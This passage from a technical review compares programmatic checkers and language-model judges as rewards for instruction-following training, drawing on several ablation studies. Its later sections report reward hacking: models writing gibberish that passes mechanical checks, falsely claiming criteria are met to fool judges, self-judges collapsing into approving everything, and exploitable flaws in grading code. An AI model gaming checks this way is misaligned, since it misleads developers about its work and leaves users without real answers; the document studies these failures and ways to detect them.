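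Another difficulty is that adding programs changed the weights as well as the grader. The rubric already covered many explicit constraints, and the code score made them count more by supplying between a third and half of the reward on prompts with checkers. Some of the improvement on IFEval may therefore come from this extra weight, and a judge's verdicts on the same constraints might have produced part of it. A run that gave those verdicts the same weight as the code score would settle this. VerIF's comparison may have a milder version of the problem, since giving every constraint to the judge probably also removed the half of the reward that VerIF reserves for hard constraints.

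Programs also run much faster than a judge. In VerIF, QwQ-32B needed eight H800 processors and about 180 seconds to grade each batch, roughly 80% of each training step. Weng and colleagues measured 313 seconds per step with rule-based rewards alone and 563 seconds when training waited for the judge. Grading some responses while the model was still writing others reduced this to 449 seconds, and a faster judge reduced it to 337. A hybrid doesn't save most of this time, because it still needs the judge for the soft constraints.

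### A small classifier in place of a judge

Ren and colleagues found a larger effect on IFEval, but their alternative to the programs was weaker. Their classifier learns without human labels to estimate the probability that a response meets a constraint. They add constraints to each instruction one at a time, and they label responses to the version with the new constraint as meeting it and responses to the previous version as violating it.

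These labels can be wrong. For example, when the new constraint is a 300-word limit, the earlier response may already meet it. Ren and colleagues report high agreement between their labels and human annotation, but even a few such errors would matter for length limits, because a program can check those almost perfectly.

Programs graded about 40% of the constraints in the training data. When the programs were removed, the classifier provided the reward for every constraint. The table gives the resulting scores, calculated from the reported drops. The IFEval scores here use the loose rule.

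| | Before training | With programs | Without programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7 | 71.7 | 67.5 |
| CFBench | 36.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 |
| FollowBench | 41.7 | 49.1 | 46.7 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 60.7 | 59.0 |
| Collie | 25.2 | 27.0 | 20.1 |

Removing the programs lowered all five scores. The model trained without them still improved on four benchmarks, but on Collie, whose constraints differ from those in training, it finished 5.1 points below its starting score. The experiment supports using programs when the only other grader is a small classifier. It is weaker evidence for using them alongside a strong judge, which might have recovered more of the lost performance.

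### The mixed result for RLCF

Viswanathan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base version that had learned only to continue text and an instruction-tuned version that had also learned to answer requests. They used direct preference optimization, which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Their main ablation uses FollowBench, which gives a model up to five constraints per request. The scores below are the share of prompts on which the instruction-tuned model met every constraint.

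| Reward | Average | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.4 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
| Programs only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| Programs and judge | 75.3 | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |

Adding programs to the judge raised the average from 73.8 to 75.3. Unexpectedly, format, which programs check best, fell by 4.7 points, while content, which they mostly can't check, rose by 11.2. Style and situation hardly changed, so the whole improvement came from content.

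Viswanathan and colleagues say little about what the programs contributed. They observe that each grader alone gives inconsistent results and that using both is more consistent. They also suggest that checklists encourage a model to attend to the whole instruction, which would help with content constraints. But this can't explain the programs' contribution, because the judge-only run used the same checklists and its content score fell.

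Chance could account for much of the drop in format and the rise in content. The published percentages fit a test with 150 format prompts and 125 content prompts, so the changes amount to 7 and 14 prompts. If the two runs were independent samples, the differences would have standard errors of about 5.5 and 6.1 points. These estimates are rough because both models answered the same prompts and some prompts share an underlying request. Still, the drop in format is well within what chance could produce, and even the rise in content is less than two standard errors.

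Programs seem to have made results worse for the base version. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two of the tests in the next table, measure how often a model judge prefers the tested model's response to one from GPT-4. The adjusted scores correct for the judge's preference for particular styles or longer responses.

| Reward | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted | AlpacaEval, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
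| Before training | 38.8 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 9.4 |
| Programs and judge | 51.7 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 10.5 |
| Judge only | 55.3 | 23.1 | 27.1 | 13.9 |

The model trained without programs did better on every measure in the table except AlpacaEval's unadjusted score, where it was slightly behind (11.0 against 11.2). On FollowBench, the gap was negligible with one constraint (70.9 against 70.6) but reached 8 points with five. Several benchmarks agree, so the two trained models probably do differ. But there was only one run of each kind, so the difference could come from the training runs rather than the programs. Viswanathan and colleagues mention in a footnote that their models varied moderately on IFEval, and they don't explain the base version's result.

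Faulty programs are another possible cause. If a faulty program passes only one of two equally good responses, the resulting 50-point gap makes RLCF more likely to keep the pair for training, and the model may learn to prefer the response that passed even though it is no better.

Even correct programs could harm a base model if its responses are often incoherent. In the Spanish translation example, the garbled text passed the program. If the judge gave the good and garbled responses 95 and 0 on that criterion, including the program would change the scores to 97.5 and 50. This would halve the gap between them, making RLCF less likely to keep a pair that the model needed to learn from. An instruction-tuned model rarely produces garbled text, so the programs would harm it less. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it. A developer could do so by removing the faulty programs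 by hand and training each version several more times.

### Wrong criteria and wrong verdicts

A judge can correctly apply a criterion that should never have been in the rubric. Dash and colleagues could distinguish this problem from mistaken verdicts because their training data list each prompt's true constraints, all of which a program can check. They trained with three sets of criteria: questions written by the starting model, questions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and the true constraints. The table gives the IFEval scores after 200 training steps, compared with 73.89 before training.

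| Grader | Starting model's criteria | DeepSeek-R1's criteria | True constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | not tested | 73.83 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.07 | 82.41 | 85.90 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.97 | 84.00 | 86.58 |
| Programs | not applicable | not applicable | 87.20 |

With the true constraints, replacing programs with the 120B judge lowered the score from 87.20 to 86.58, a drop of 0.62 points. Keeping that judge but replacing the true constraints with DeepSeek-R1's criteria lowered it to 84.00, a further drop of 2.58 points. Wrong criteria therefore lowered the score about four times as much as bad judging did. With the 20B judge, the two drops were 1.30 and 3.49 points.

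Bad verdicts did surprisingly little harm, given that these judges accepted more than a quarter of the violations that programs caught. This may be partly because the judges' errors produce far more ties than reversed preferences. If the errors are also independent across responses, they largely average out.

In the fever example, the parent never asked for a 150-word limit. If the rubric includes one anyway, every longer response loses a point, and training will reliably produce shorter advice. A judge's occasional miscounts have less effect because they fall on both long and short responses and tend to average out.

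However, good criteria are not enough if the judge is poor. When the starting model acted as the judge, training with DeepSeek-R1's criteria produced no improvement. The effects of the criteria and the judge also depend on each other. Moving from the 20B judge to the 120B judge added 5.90 points with the worst criteria but only 0.68 with the true constraints, perhaps because the larger judge handles vague or badly divided questions more sensibly. The loss from wrong criteria measured with one judge would therefore not carry over to another.

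Some of DeepSeek-R1's criteria may also have been useful but irrelevant to IFEval. Dash and colleagues give examples of errors, such as asking whether a response is engaging when the user didn't request that, or combining two requirements in one question. But their examples of good criteria include whether each bullet point is about Paris, which the user requested but IFEval's programs would ignore. Training on such a criterion could improve the response without raising the IFEval score. The 2.58 points therefore measure how far the criteria differ from the benchmark, and that difference may be only partly due to mistakes.

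RLCF provides some further evidence that the criteria matter. Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists that a model wrote from the instruction alone with checklists that it wrote after seeing responses of varying quality. The second method raised the FollowBench average from 72.8 to 75.3, a larger gain than the 1.5 points from adding programs. On IFEval under the strict rule, the model scored 69.5 with the first method, three points below its starting score, and 72.6 with the second, about the same as its starting score. There was almost no difference on InFoBench, another test of instruction following. A developer with a reasonably good judge should probably review the criteria next rather than look for a better judge.

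### Less noise in exchange for partial credit

Dash and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about when separate verdicts should train a model better than one verdict on the whole response. They assume that the ideal reward is 1 if a response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, and they compare how close each kind of grading comes to that ideal on average.

Averaging separate verdicts reduces noise, but it also gives partial credit. Even with a perfect grader, a response that meets two of three criteria scores 2/3, although the ideal score is 0 if every criterion must be met.

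The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the score and the ideal reward, measures both effects. It equals the square of the average difference plus the variance. The overall verdict has sensitivity p and specificity q, and the separate verdicts have sensitivity p′ and specificity q′. For a response that meets every criterion, separate verdicts are at least as good as the overall verdict whenever p′ is at least p.

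For a response that violates something, let m be the share of the K criteria that it does meet. The judge accepts each of those with probability p′ and each violated criterion with probability 1 − q′, so the average score is:

E = m × p′ + (1 − m) × (1 − q′)

The ideal reward is 0, so E is the average mistake. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, the variance is at most 1/(4K). The overall verdict on the same response is wrong with probability 1 − q, and since a wrong verdict is off by 1, its mean squared error is also 1 − q. Separate verdicts are therefore guaranteed to be at least as good if:

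E² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

The next table applies this reasoning to a prompt with three criteria, using the rates measured for GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.477, q = 0.662, p′ = 0.873, q′ = 0.717). It gives the exact mean squared error instead of the upper bound. The last column assumes three programs that never make a mistake.

| Criteria met | Ideal reward | One overall verdict | Three verdicts from the judge | Three perfect programs |
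|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0 |

Separate verdicts do better in every row except the one for the response that nearly succeeds. That problem comes from averaging the verdicts rather than from errors in them, so perfect programs don't solve it. Adding criteria doesn't solve it either, because a larger K reduces only the variance. With these rates, the guarantee never covers a failed response that meets more than about half of its criteria, however long the list is.

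Dash and colleagues report that 81.5% of their responses satisfied a related condition, which compares the average mistakes but ignores the variance. Fully correct responses satisfy this condition automatically, and the starting model gets about 74% of IFEval prompts right. If the tested responses had the same success rate, only about 29% of the failed ones satisfied the condition.

Partial credit may also do less harm than the argument implies. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so an error that raises every response's score by the same amount cancels out. Strict success also isn't always the right goal. A response about a fever that lacks only a bulleted list is still useful to a parent, and a developer who gave the list criterion 1 point out of 20 presumably wants to give credit for the rest.

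The training results partly support the argument. After 500 steps with the 20B judge, separate verdicts produced an IFEval score of 84.20, compared with 80.80 for overall verdicts. With the 120B judge, overall verdicts scored slightly higher, at 85.58 compared with 85.00. This fits the prediction that separate verdicts help most when overall verdicts are noisy.

But based on the measured rates, there should have been a clear advantage with the larger judge too. Dash and colleagues again suggest that some overall verdicts reject a response because of content that IFEval's programs don't check. If they are right, the table above makes the overall verdict look worse than it is.

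### What these experiments cannot show

All the ablations started from models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Weng and colleagues also trained larger models with the full reward, and IFEval scores rose by 2.1 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 6.3 for GLM-4.7-Flash, but they didn't repeat those runs without programs. Programs added 3.5 points to the IFEval score of a model at 65.7, but models that already score above 95 can't gain that much. Programs might still help those models with rarer or more complicated constraints, but measuring that would require a harder test.

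Most settings also seem to have had only one training run, and Dash and colleagues report the best of several runs with different learning rates. If IFEval scores varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of, say, 1.5 points, two runs with identical settings would differ about one time in five by at least 2.8 points, which is VerIF's gain from programs. Detecting a real difference of that size with 80% probability would take about five runs per setting. Weng and colleagues estimate 672 processor hours for their 7B run, so ten such runs, enough to compare two settings, would need about 6,700 hours, which helps explain why single runs are common. The agreement between three separate teams makes it more likely that programs do help on IFEval, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

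The benchmarks also favour programs, because IFEval scores responses with the same kind of code that provides the reward. In the experiment by Dash and colleagues, training and testing even use the same 25 types of instruction. Evidence on qualities that a program can't check is thin and mixed. The results favour programs by 0.9 points on WritingBench, but go against them by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard for RLCF's base model.

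None of the five ablations tests its models on medical, legal or financial work. The 3,000 decision-support prompts from Weng and colleagues come closest, but a language model wrote them and the evaluation used general benchmarks. Grading by program could matter less in medicine because fewer criteria may be checkable, or more because a wrong dose is dangerous. A faulty answer key would also do more damage there, because the trained model would give the wrong dose to every user.

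A useful experiment would use one set of clinical rubrics with fixed criteria and weights. One group of models would train with a judge grading every criterion. Another would train with programs replacing the judge on the criteria where they had passed a test. Each group would need several training runs. Physicians would then grade the models' responses without knowing which model wrote them, and would also assess qualities the rubric didn't cover.

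## Reports from use: gaming, faulty checkers and developers' practice

Average benchmark scores can hide failures that are obvious to anyone who reads the responses. A model can score well on IFEval while writing gibberish, and a checker with a bug still returns a verdict. Case reports can show that such failures happen, and often how, but few include an estimate of how common they are, because researchers tend to publish striking examples rather than random samples.

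### Satisfying the letter of a check

A model can game a checker without intending to cheat. Training reinforces whatever the checker passes, so if a meaningless response happens to pass, the model will produce more responses like it. When a prompt sets many mechanical rules, meaningless text is more likely to pass than real content, which gives the model more chances to break a rule.

Guo and colleagues published examples from training Qwen2.5-7B without a check on the user's intent. In one, the model had to say whether a review of a closed restaurant was positive or negative and explain briefly. The response also had to be in capital letters, have at least two italic passages and use the letter y fewer than three times. The model wrote "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY", which meets all three mechanical rules but doesn't address the review. In another, the model had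 to name the basketball team based in Plymouth, using at least two placeholders in square brackets. It filled its response with placeholders such as [author] and [city] and never named the team.

These prompts are more unusual than most real requests. Guo and colleagues built them by adding constraints over five rounds, with up to 15 mechanical ones in the last round. A rubric with one or two checks probably gives the model less incentive to write gibberish, because a real answer can easily pass them.

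To measure gaming, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions that invite known shortcuts, along with programs that detect those shortcuts. The detectors look for copied placeholders, lists of dummy entries, trivial repetition and section markers with no content. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions for which the response matches at least one of these patterns. The traps never affect the reward, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid the detectors.

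When scripts alone supplied the reward, the hack rate peaked at 65.74%. Adding a judge for the soft criteria lowered it slightly. A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version, a common safeguard, didn't prevent the gaming. The separate intent check worked, even with a 7B model as the judge, and a 32B model did only slightly better.

Guo and colleagues report that the intent check lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the peak of 65.74%. If removing the judge's criteria raised the rate only slightly, a run with those criteria but no intent check should have peaked far above 14.53%. The 14.53% may come from the starting model or from a different point in training. The evidence that the check reduces hacking is stronger than the evidence for the size of the reduction.

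A developer who chose a model by IFEval score would have picked one that games the checks. A run without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high hack rate. That was higher than any score achieved with the check in the main results, including the 87.43% scored by a model with 32 billion parameters.

The traps are designed to provoke shortcuts, so the 65.74% hack rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary responses would be gibberish. The detectors also recognize only known shortcuts, so a model that found a new one would look honest. On FollowBench, the 7B model trained with the intent check improved on format (from 60.7% to 73.3%) but fell on content (from 57.6% to 48.8%). The content percentages are consistent with a drop of 11 prompts out of 125, which could be chance, but they give no reason to think that a low hack rate guarantees good content.

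### Pleasing a judge

Strings of placeholders are less likely to pass a judge, which assesses meaning. A response is more likely to pass if it describes a good answer instead of giving one, as did the overviews that models wrote in early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. For the fever question, such an overview might read: "This answer gives the correct dose for the child's weight, lists the warning signs and explains the reasoning." Each criterion has a matching phrase, so a lenient judge could mark them all as met, although the parent still doesn't know what dose to give.

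Viswanathan and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking. They cite an earlier team that had a similar problem with reward models that follow written instructions and solved it by adding three instructions to every case. Viswanathan's team addressed it by giving every checklist the extra criterion, which calls for a direct response and has the maximum weight of 100.

One of their published checklists shows how much difference this criterion can make. It concerns how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects the delivery of incident command in the fire service. Its five criteria have weights of 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75, which total 420, and the extra criterion adds 100. An overview that convinced the judge on the original five but failed the extra one would score 420/520, or 81%. A real answer that met all six would beat it, and RLCF would probably keep the pair for training because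 of the large gap on the extra criterion. But a real answer that failed the criteria on logical flow and on covering several effects, with weights of 90 and 80, would score only 67% and lose to the overview. The extra criterion therefore works best when the model already writes good answers some of the time.

Viswanathan and colleagues show that judges can reward this behaviour, but they give no rate of overviews before or after the change, so it is unclear how often judges reward it or how completely the remedy works. The extra criterion also combines two requirements, directness and a suitable tone, although they recommend that each criterion cover one aspect. A developer can't tell from a low score whether the model avoided the question or answered it too casually.

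In *OPD Before RL*, the science model's score halved once the judge stopped crediting unsupported claims, which suggests that the problem can be large. The case also suggests that changing the judge's instructions is a more direct remedy than adding a criterion. An extra criterion doesn't stop the judge from accepting the same empty claims on all the others.

### When the model grades itself

A separate judge stays the same while the model trains, so the model can raise its reward only by writing responses that the judge scores higher. Dash and colleagues also tried an arrangement that uses fewer computing resources, in which the model judges its own responses. The writer and the judge then share parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so every update changes both. The reward can rise because the responses get better or because the judge becomes more lenient, and the training objective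 does not favour better responses over leniency.

In Dash and colleagues' experiment, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 before training to 55.1 by step 400. They attribute this to what they call always-yes collapse, in which the judge approves almost every response on almost every criterion. Good and bad responses then receive the same reward, so the model can no longer learn from the difference between them.

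They give two reasons why self-grading is prone to this. The judge has the same blind spots as the writer, so it is most likely to be overconfident about the kind of response the model tends to produce. The two also share parameters, so making the judge more lenient directly raises the reward.

Another of their runs used the starting model as a fixed judge. This judge had the same blind spots, but training produced neither improvement nor collapse. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from letting the judge change along with the writer, though the two runs differ in length and perhaps in other settings.

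Dash and colleagues tested three remedies together:

- The judge votes several times on each criterion, which reduces random errors.
- The model also trains as a judge on examples with known verdicts. Some runs add its own recent responses, labelled by the votes when these are clear enough. With three votes, only a unanimous yes counts as a pass, and at most one yes counts as a fail.
- A penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on responses that failed at least one criterion.

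Under the published rule, the penalty also applies to criteria that a failing response met, so a heavy penalty can teach the judge to reject correct work. This may explain why the lighter penalty did better.

| Self-grading setup | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 |
| Known verdicts, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Known verdicts, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
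| Known verdicts and recent responses, three votes | 76.27 |
| Known verdicts and recent responses, eight votes | 77.02 |

The best self-grading version gained 3.1 points in 100 steps, compared with about 8.5 and 10 points in 200 steps with the two separate GPT-OSS judges. The difference in length makes the comparison somewhat unfair, and 100 steps is also too short to show that the remedies would still prevent a collapse at step 400.

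The remedies also reduce the savings that made self-grading attractive, because someone has to supply the known verdicts. Where a program can easily supply them, it could have graded the criterion itself, so self-grading is easiest to stabilize on the criteria that least need a judge.

The experiment suggests an easy way to detect such a collapse in any training run that relies on a judge. Dash and colleagues could see the collapse because the reward did not use IFEval's programs. A developer can likewise keep some checkable prompts out of training and score the model's responses to them with a program. If that score falls while the reward rises, the judge has probably become too lenient or the model has learned to exploit it.

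### Errors in generated checkers

Checking programs don't become more lenient during training, but they can contain errors from the start. The most favourable report comes from Peng and colleagues, who found "nearly no errors" when they inspected VerIF's checkers by hand. They attribute this to the simplicity of the scripts, which cover only length, format and keywords.

The team doesn't say how many scripts they read or how many errors they found. VerInstruct has roughly 30,000 length and keyword constraints, so an error rate of 1% would mean about 300 faulty checkers. Generated programs also gave weak results in the team's pilot, which is another reason for caution.

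Language models can misread even slightly harder requirements when they write checkers. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, describes how people corrected checkers that a language model had written. One was supposed to confirm that a response used Markdown, the notation for headings, lists and bold text. It required a heading, a list and emphasis together, so it would reject a response whose only Markdown was a bulleted list. The reviewers changed it to accept any one of the three. This removes the false fails, but a page of plain prose now passes if it contains a single bold word.

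In another case, the model added a word count to a function meant only to check for JSON. A separate checker already covered length, so a response that was too long would have lost credit twice. Testing the JSON check only on short responses would not have revealed this.

*VerifierBench* (2026) tests checkers that coding agents write for the work of other agents, such as a customer service task or a software repair. It attributes the failures of 16 checkers, from 12 tasks, to conditions that the task never set. In a banking task, the checker's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless query for a customer's dispute history, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. In a repair of the plotting library Matplotlib, two checkers prohibited changes to a folder that the task allowed the agent to edit, and each rejected all four correct solutions.

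A third case resembles the search for "stiff neck". A checker for a shopping task used a list of keywords to recognize three office items. The list didn't include headphones, so the checker counted only two items and rejected every correct solution. Two other checkers, written at a high effort setting, also left out headphones. Developers who generate several checkers and compare their verdicts to catch errors will therefore miss a mistake that all the checkers share.

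Some constraint checkers can pass their own tests and still fail when a prompt combines two constraints. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes an audit of constraint checkers that found 5,733 discrepancies, equal to 10.2% of the recorded failures. In 503 of these cases, a code block in the response had interfered with another check. For example, if a model wrote five sentences and a code block, the checker might count eight sentences because it also split the code at its full stops. Numbered lists caused a similar error because the checker treated the full stop in "1." as the end of a sentence.

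The same audit found that 106 of 189 logic puzzles had clues that allowed more than one valid solution. A checker that accepts only the stored solution rejects the others, and no correction to the parsing would prevent this.

The audit also reports 99.98% agreement with a second set of programs over 25,000 checks. The figure excludes checks with a known discrepancy, so it isn't the overall accuracy. It shows that the code works as intended in ordinary cases, but unusual cases can add up to as much as the 10.2%.

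Checkers in published benchmarks have faults too. *Veritas* (2026) had a language model read about 43,000 lines of grading code for 82 public agent tasks and report suspected defects. A second model then tried to refute each report. Of the 715 reports that cited real code, 158 survived. *Veritas* does not count a surviving report as a confirmed defect until someone has run a counterexample against the real checker.

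Two of the reported defects would be easy to exploit. One evaluator checked an analysis script for five text patterns, and a single line of code that never runs could satisfy all five. Another graded a list of genes but left wrong entries out when it calculated precision, the share of listed genes that are correct. An agent could therefore add any number of wrong genes without losing points.

So the "nearly no errors" of simple scripts probably doesn't extend to harder checks. But these audits don't give an error rate for rubric checkers. Most of them concern agent tasks, where a program has to recognize many valid ways to change a database or a codebase, and several count defects without giving a comparable total. Checking a paracetamol dose is harder than counting words and easier than testing a software repair, so the dose checker's error rate is likely to fall between those of the other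 two.

Checker crashes are a separate source of error, because Weng and colleagues count them as failed criteria. The effect on training depends on whether a checker crashes on all the responses to a prompt or only some. Late in training, the rubric and code scores each supply half of the reward. Suppose a prompt at that stage has two checkers and 16 responses of equal quality. If one checker crashes on every response, all the rewards fall by 0.25. Training subtracts the group's average reward, so the error cancels out.

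If the checker crashes on only four responses, perhaps because they contain an unusual symbol, the error doesn't cancel out. Those four end up 0.19 below the group's average and the other twelve 0.06 above it. Weng and colleagues multiply these differences by six, giving −1.13 and +0.38. The model learns to avoid the symbol, although no criterion mentions it. They don't report how often checkers crashed during training, but they recommend auditing generated checkers before deployment.

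### What developers report

Public accounts of how companies grade instruction following have moved from using programs alone to combining them with other methods. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was an early case of reinforcement learning on instruction following. According to Peng and colleagues, its reward covered only hard constraints. Guo and colleagues credit the Tülu 3 team with the first study of reward hacking in this setting. As a safeguard, the team stopped training when the model's general abilities began to decline. Pyatkin and colleagues later combined the results of program checks with scores from a reward model.

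Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes a division much like VerIF's. Code evaluates instructions with verifiable outputs, such as length limits, and a language model judges those that need a closer reading. A further check looks for false claims that an instruction was followed, the same kind of gaming as in *OPD Before RL*. Zhipu AI's 2025 report on GLM-4.5 describes feedback that combines deterministic rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. The training prompts cover 151 narrow types of constraint, and according to the report, the combined feedback reduced reward hacking.

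Weng and colleagues cite the technical reports on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, along with the Kimi K2 report, as signs that rubrics, judges and programs all have practical value in large-scale training. This general remark doesn't establish how DeepSeek or Xiaomi divides the criteria for instruction following.

The reports on Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 are good evidence that developers of large models consider a hybrid worth building, but they give little evidence of how much each part contributes. Neither gives the share of instructions graded by code, or compares a model trained with the code checks to one trained without them. When a report credits a mixed reward with reducing hacking, the cause could be the rules, the reward model, the critiques or better prompts.

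Company researchers do publish such comparisons for smaller models. Dash and colleagues work at Cohere, most of Weng's team works at China Telecom, and part of the RLCF work took place at Apple. Their experiments are more informative than the reports on large models, but a method that a company's researchers test on a 7B model isn't necessarily the one it uses in its products.

These reports would be much more useful if developers included the share of criteria and of the reward that programs decide, the share of checkers that failed an audit, and the results of one training run without the programs. That run would be expensive for a large model, but the other figures should already be in the grading logs.

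### Criteria that change during grading

Laboratories that train models usually decide in advance what the criteria are and how each will be checked. *Who Validates the Validators?*, by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, describes EvalGen, a 2024 research tool that leaves both decisions to the person who knows the task. EvalGen suggests criteria for a user's prompt, and the user decides whether code or a prompt to a language model should check each one. The tool then writes several versions of each check and, while the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, looks for the versions that agree best with those marks.

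In a study with nine practitioners, Shankar and colleagues observed what they call criteria drift, in which people's criteria change as they grade outputs. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but reading the outputs also helped them work out what they wanted, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen.

In the fever example, an author might start with a program that checks for a bulleted list of warning signs. After reading a response that numbers the signs in order of urgency, the author may decide that the order matters more than the bullets. The old checker would penalize this better response, and the revised criterion needs a judge. A judge model's prompt is easy to reword, whereas code may need rewriting and new tests. Scores from before the change also aren't comparable with later ones, so the author has to grade the old responses again.

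A study of nine people can't show how often criteria change or whether the changes improve them. Some drift may be inconsistency, as when a tired grader becomes stricter. But Viswanathan and colleagues found some support for the idea that seeing responses helps. Checklists that a model wrote after seeing responses mostly trained better models than those it wrote from the instruction alone, and they also did better in direct comparisons. When the team compared the checklists manually on 50 instructions, they preferred the ones written after seeing responses 56% of the time and the others 38%. GPT-4o chose them by 51.2% to 40.6% on 500 instructions, but it rated them as less comprehensive, while the team had rated them as more comprehensive.

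This favours a short trial before anyone writes the final checkers. A rubric author can grade a few dozen varied responses by hand, revise the criteria, and then choose code or a judge for each criterion. The criteria should stay fixed during a training run, because if the reward changes midway, it is hard to tell whether a change in scores comes from the model or the criteria. The author can still read samples during training and save any revisions for the next run.
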